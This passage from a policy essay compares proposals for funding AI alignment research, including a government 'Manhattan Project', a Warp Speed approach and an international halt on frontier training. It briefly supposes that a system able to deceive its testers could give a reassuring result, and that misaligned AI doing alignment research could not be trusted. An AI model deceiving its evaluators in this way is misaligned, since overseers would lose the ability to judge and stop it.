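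Critics could fairly object that a faster grant doesn't create a way to test for success, and that a centre which takes more than 18 months to reach full strength may open too late. The best reply is that the centre would work on such tests, which are useful to people who disagree about the danger. DARPA's Kathleen Fisher, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *The Launch Sequence*, thinks research on trustworthy safeguards "must go much faster than it has been". The plan is best suited to building new tests and to problems whose solutions people can already score, and it doesn't include a commitment to solve alignment by a deadline.

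### A Manhattan Project or a Warp Speed

A much bigger proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), called for the US government to compel the leading AI companies to work together on safety. The companies would carry out their riskiest training in government data centres cut off from the internet, and outside scientists could study the insides of large models. This would directly address two of the six conditions, computing power and access to frontier models.

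The government would also spend several billion dollars training models more powerful than companies could afford, to learn about their dangers years in advance. The essay acknowledges that this could create a runaway superintelligence, a system far beyond human abilities. It argues that it would be better to find out under controlled conditions, and that a frightening result would give the government solid grounds for shutting the project down.

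That is a serious argument, but it assumes that the testers would recognise the danger. A system that could deceive them might produce a reassuring result. The lead would also cost far more today than in 2023, when the essay put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million. The original Manhattan Project had a clear test, which was whether the bomb exploded. A project that measured its success by how capable its models were would also have a clear test, but it would not show whether they were safe.

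In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye calls for a public programme with clear objectives and benchmarks, but its goal is an automated AI researcher that does ten years' work in one. He is certain that the right effort would achieve this within a year. His plan is meant to speed up AI, yet it is named after a vaccine programme that worked by testing its candidates before anyone relied on them.

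Supporters of national projects take the problem of controlling AI seriously. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for the government to assess the best control techniques before deciding which capabilities to build, but also to balance this against an "imperative for speed" in the competition with China. Safety is likely to lose priority to speed, because there is a deadline but no agreed test for safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends checking continuously whether such a project is on track to solve alignment. These checks would help if the people doing them could stop the project.

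### Money that distorts research or speeds up AI

Public money could do harm even without a crash programme. It may pull researchers towards whatever the funder can measure. Chen's agents produced ten improvements within days, while a theorist working on the central problem might have nothing to report for years. An official who has to justify a budget will prefer work like Chen's. The Foundation for American Innovation also feared that a large government project would crowd out or duplicate the work of existing alignment groups, and suggested letting those groups shape the project's priorities or even run it.

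Another worry is that safety research makes AI more capable. The Stanford project that AISI funded, for example, is meant to make training more predictable, but the researchers will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, any developer could use it to build stronger models. Chen's system of agents could also be used to make AI more capable if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of ability.

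The best reply is that companies already have strong reasons to pay for capability research, so a small public grant adds little to it but can make a large difference to work that companies neglect. This argument is persuasive for most grants, but weaker for a project that happens to discover a much better training method, because one such discovery could outweigh dozens of harmless projects. A funder could ask reviewers to flag these cases and agree in advance on what to keep private, although secrecy also makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes.

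The risk of distortion is easier to manage. A funder can reserve part of its budget for problems where progress can't be scored and judge those grants by different standards. AISI has already funded theory, which shows that public bodies don't have to limit themselves to work with measurable results.

### Whether research can catch up without a halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment in time and that governments should stop the race to superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, somewhat less than developers used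 for several near-frontier models of 2025. Inspectors would monitor large groups of AI chips, and governments would restrict research on better algorithms.

The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include a strong alignment field that has been solving related problems for years, and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues also reject the hope that AI will do the alignment research itself. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. People would also need a reason to trust the work of systems whose own alignment was in doubt. Bowkis and colleagues share much of this concern but respond with a list of research to fund.

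The strongest objection to the halt is that nobody has agreed to it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing and estimate that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Refusing to fund alignment research in the meantime would not slow anyone down. A halt would also give researchers time, but they would still lack a test of success and could not train more capable systems to try their methods on. Scher and colleagues could reply that decades of careful work on existing models would be worth more than an experiment that humanity might not survive. If the central problem needs decades, that reply is hard to answer, and no improvement in grant-making would be enough.

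Fox suggests that a large research effort could help settle how hard the problem is, and that if it failed, policymakers would learn not to count on a solution. But a programme without a success test can produce papers for years without anyone admitting failure. To learn how hard the problem is, governments would have to write down beforehand which results they expect by which date, and what they will do if they don't get them.

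A middle course between racing and halting is to control the pace of AI research. In July 2026, according to the IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The IFP recommends that countries develop ways to verify what others are doing with AI. Research on verification suits fast funding better than alignment research does, because researchers can test a method by having one team hide a training run in a data centre while another tries to find it.
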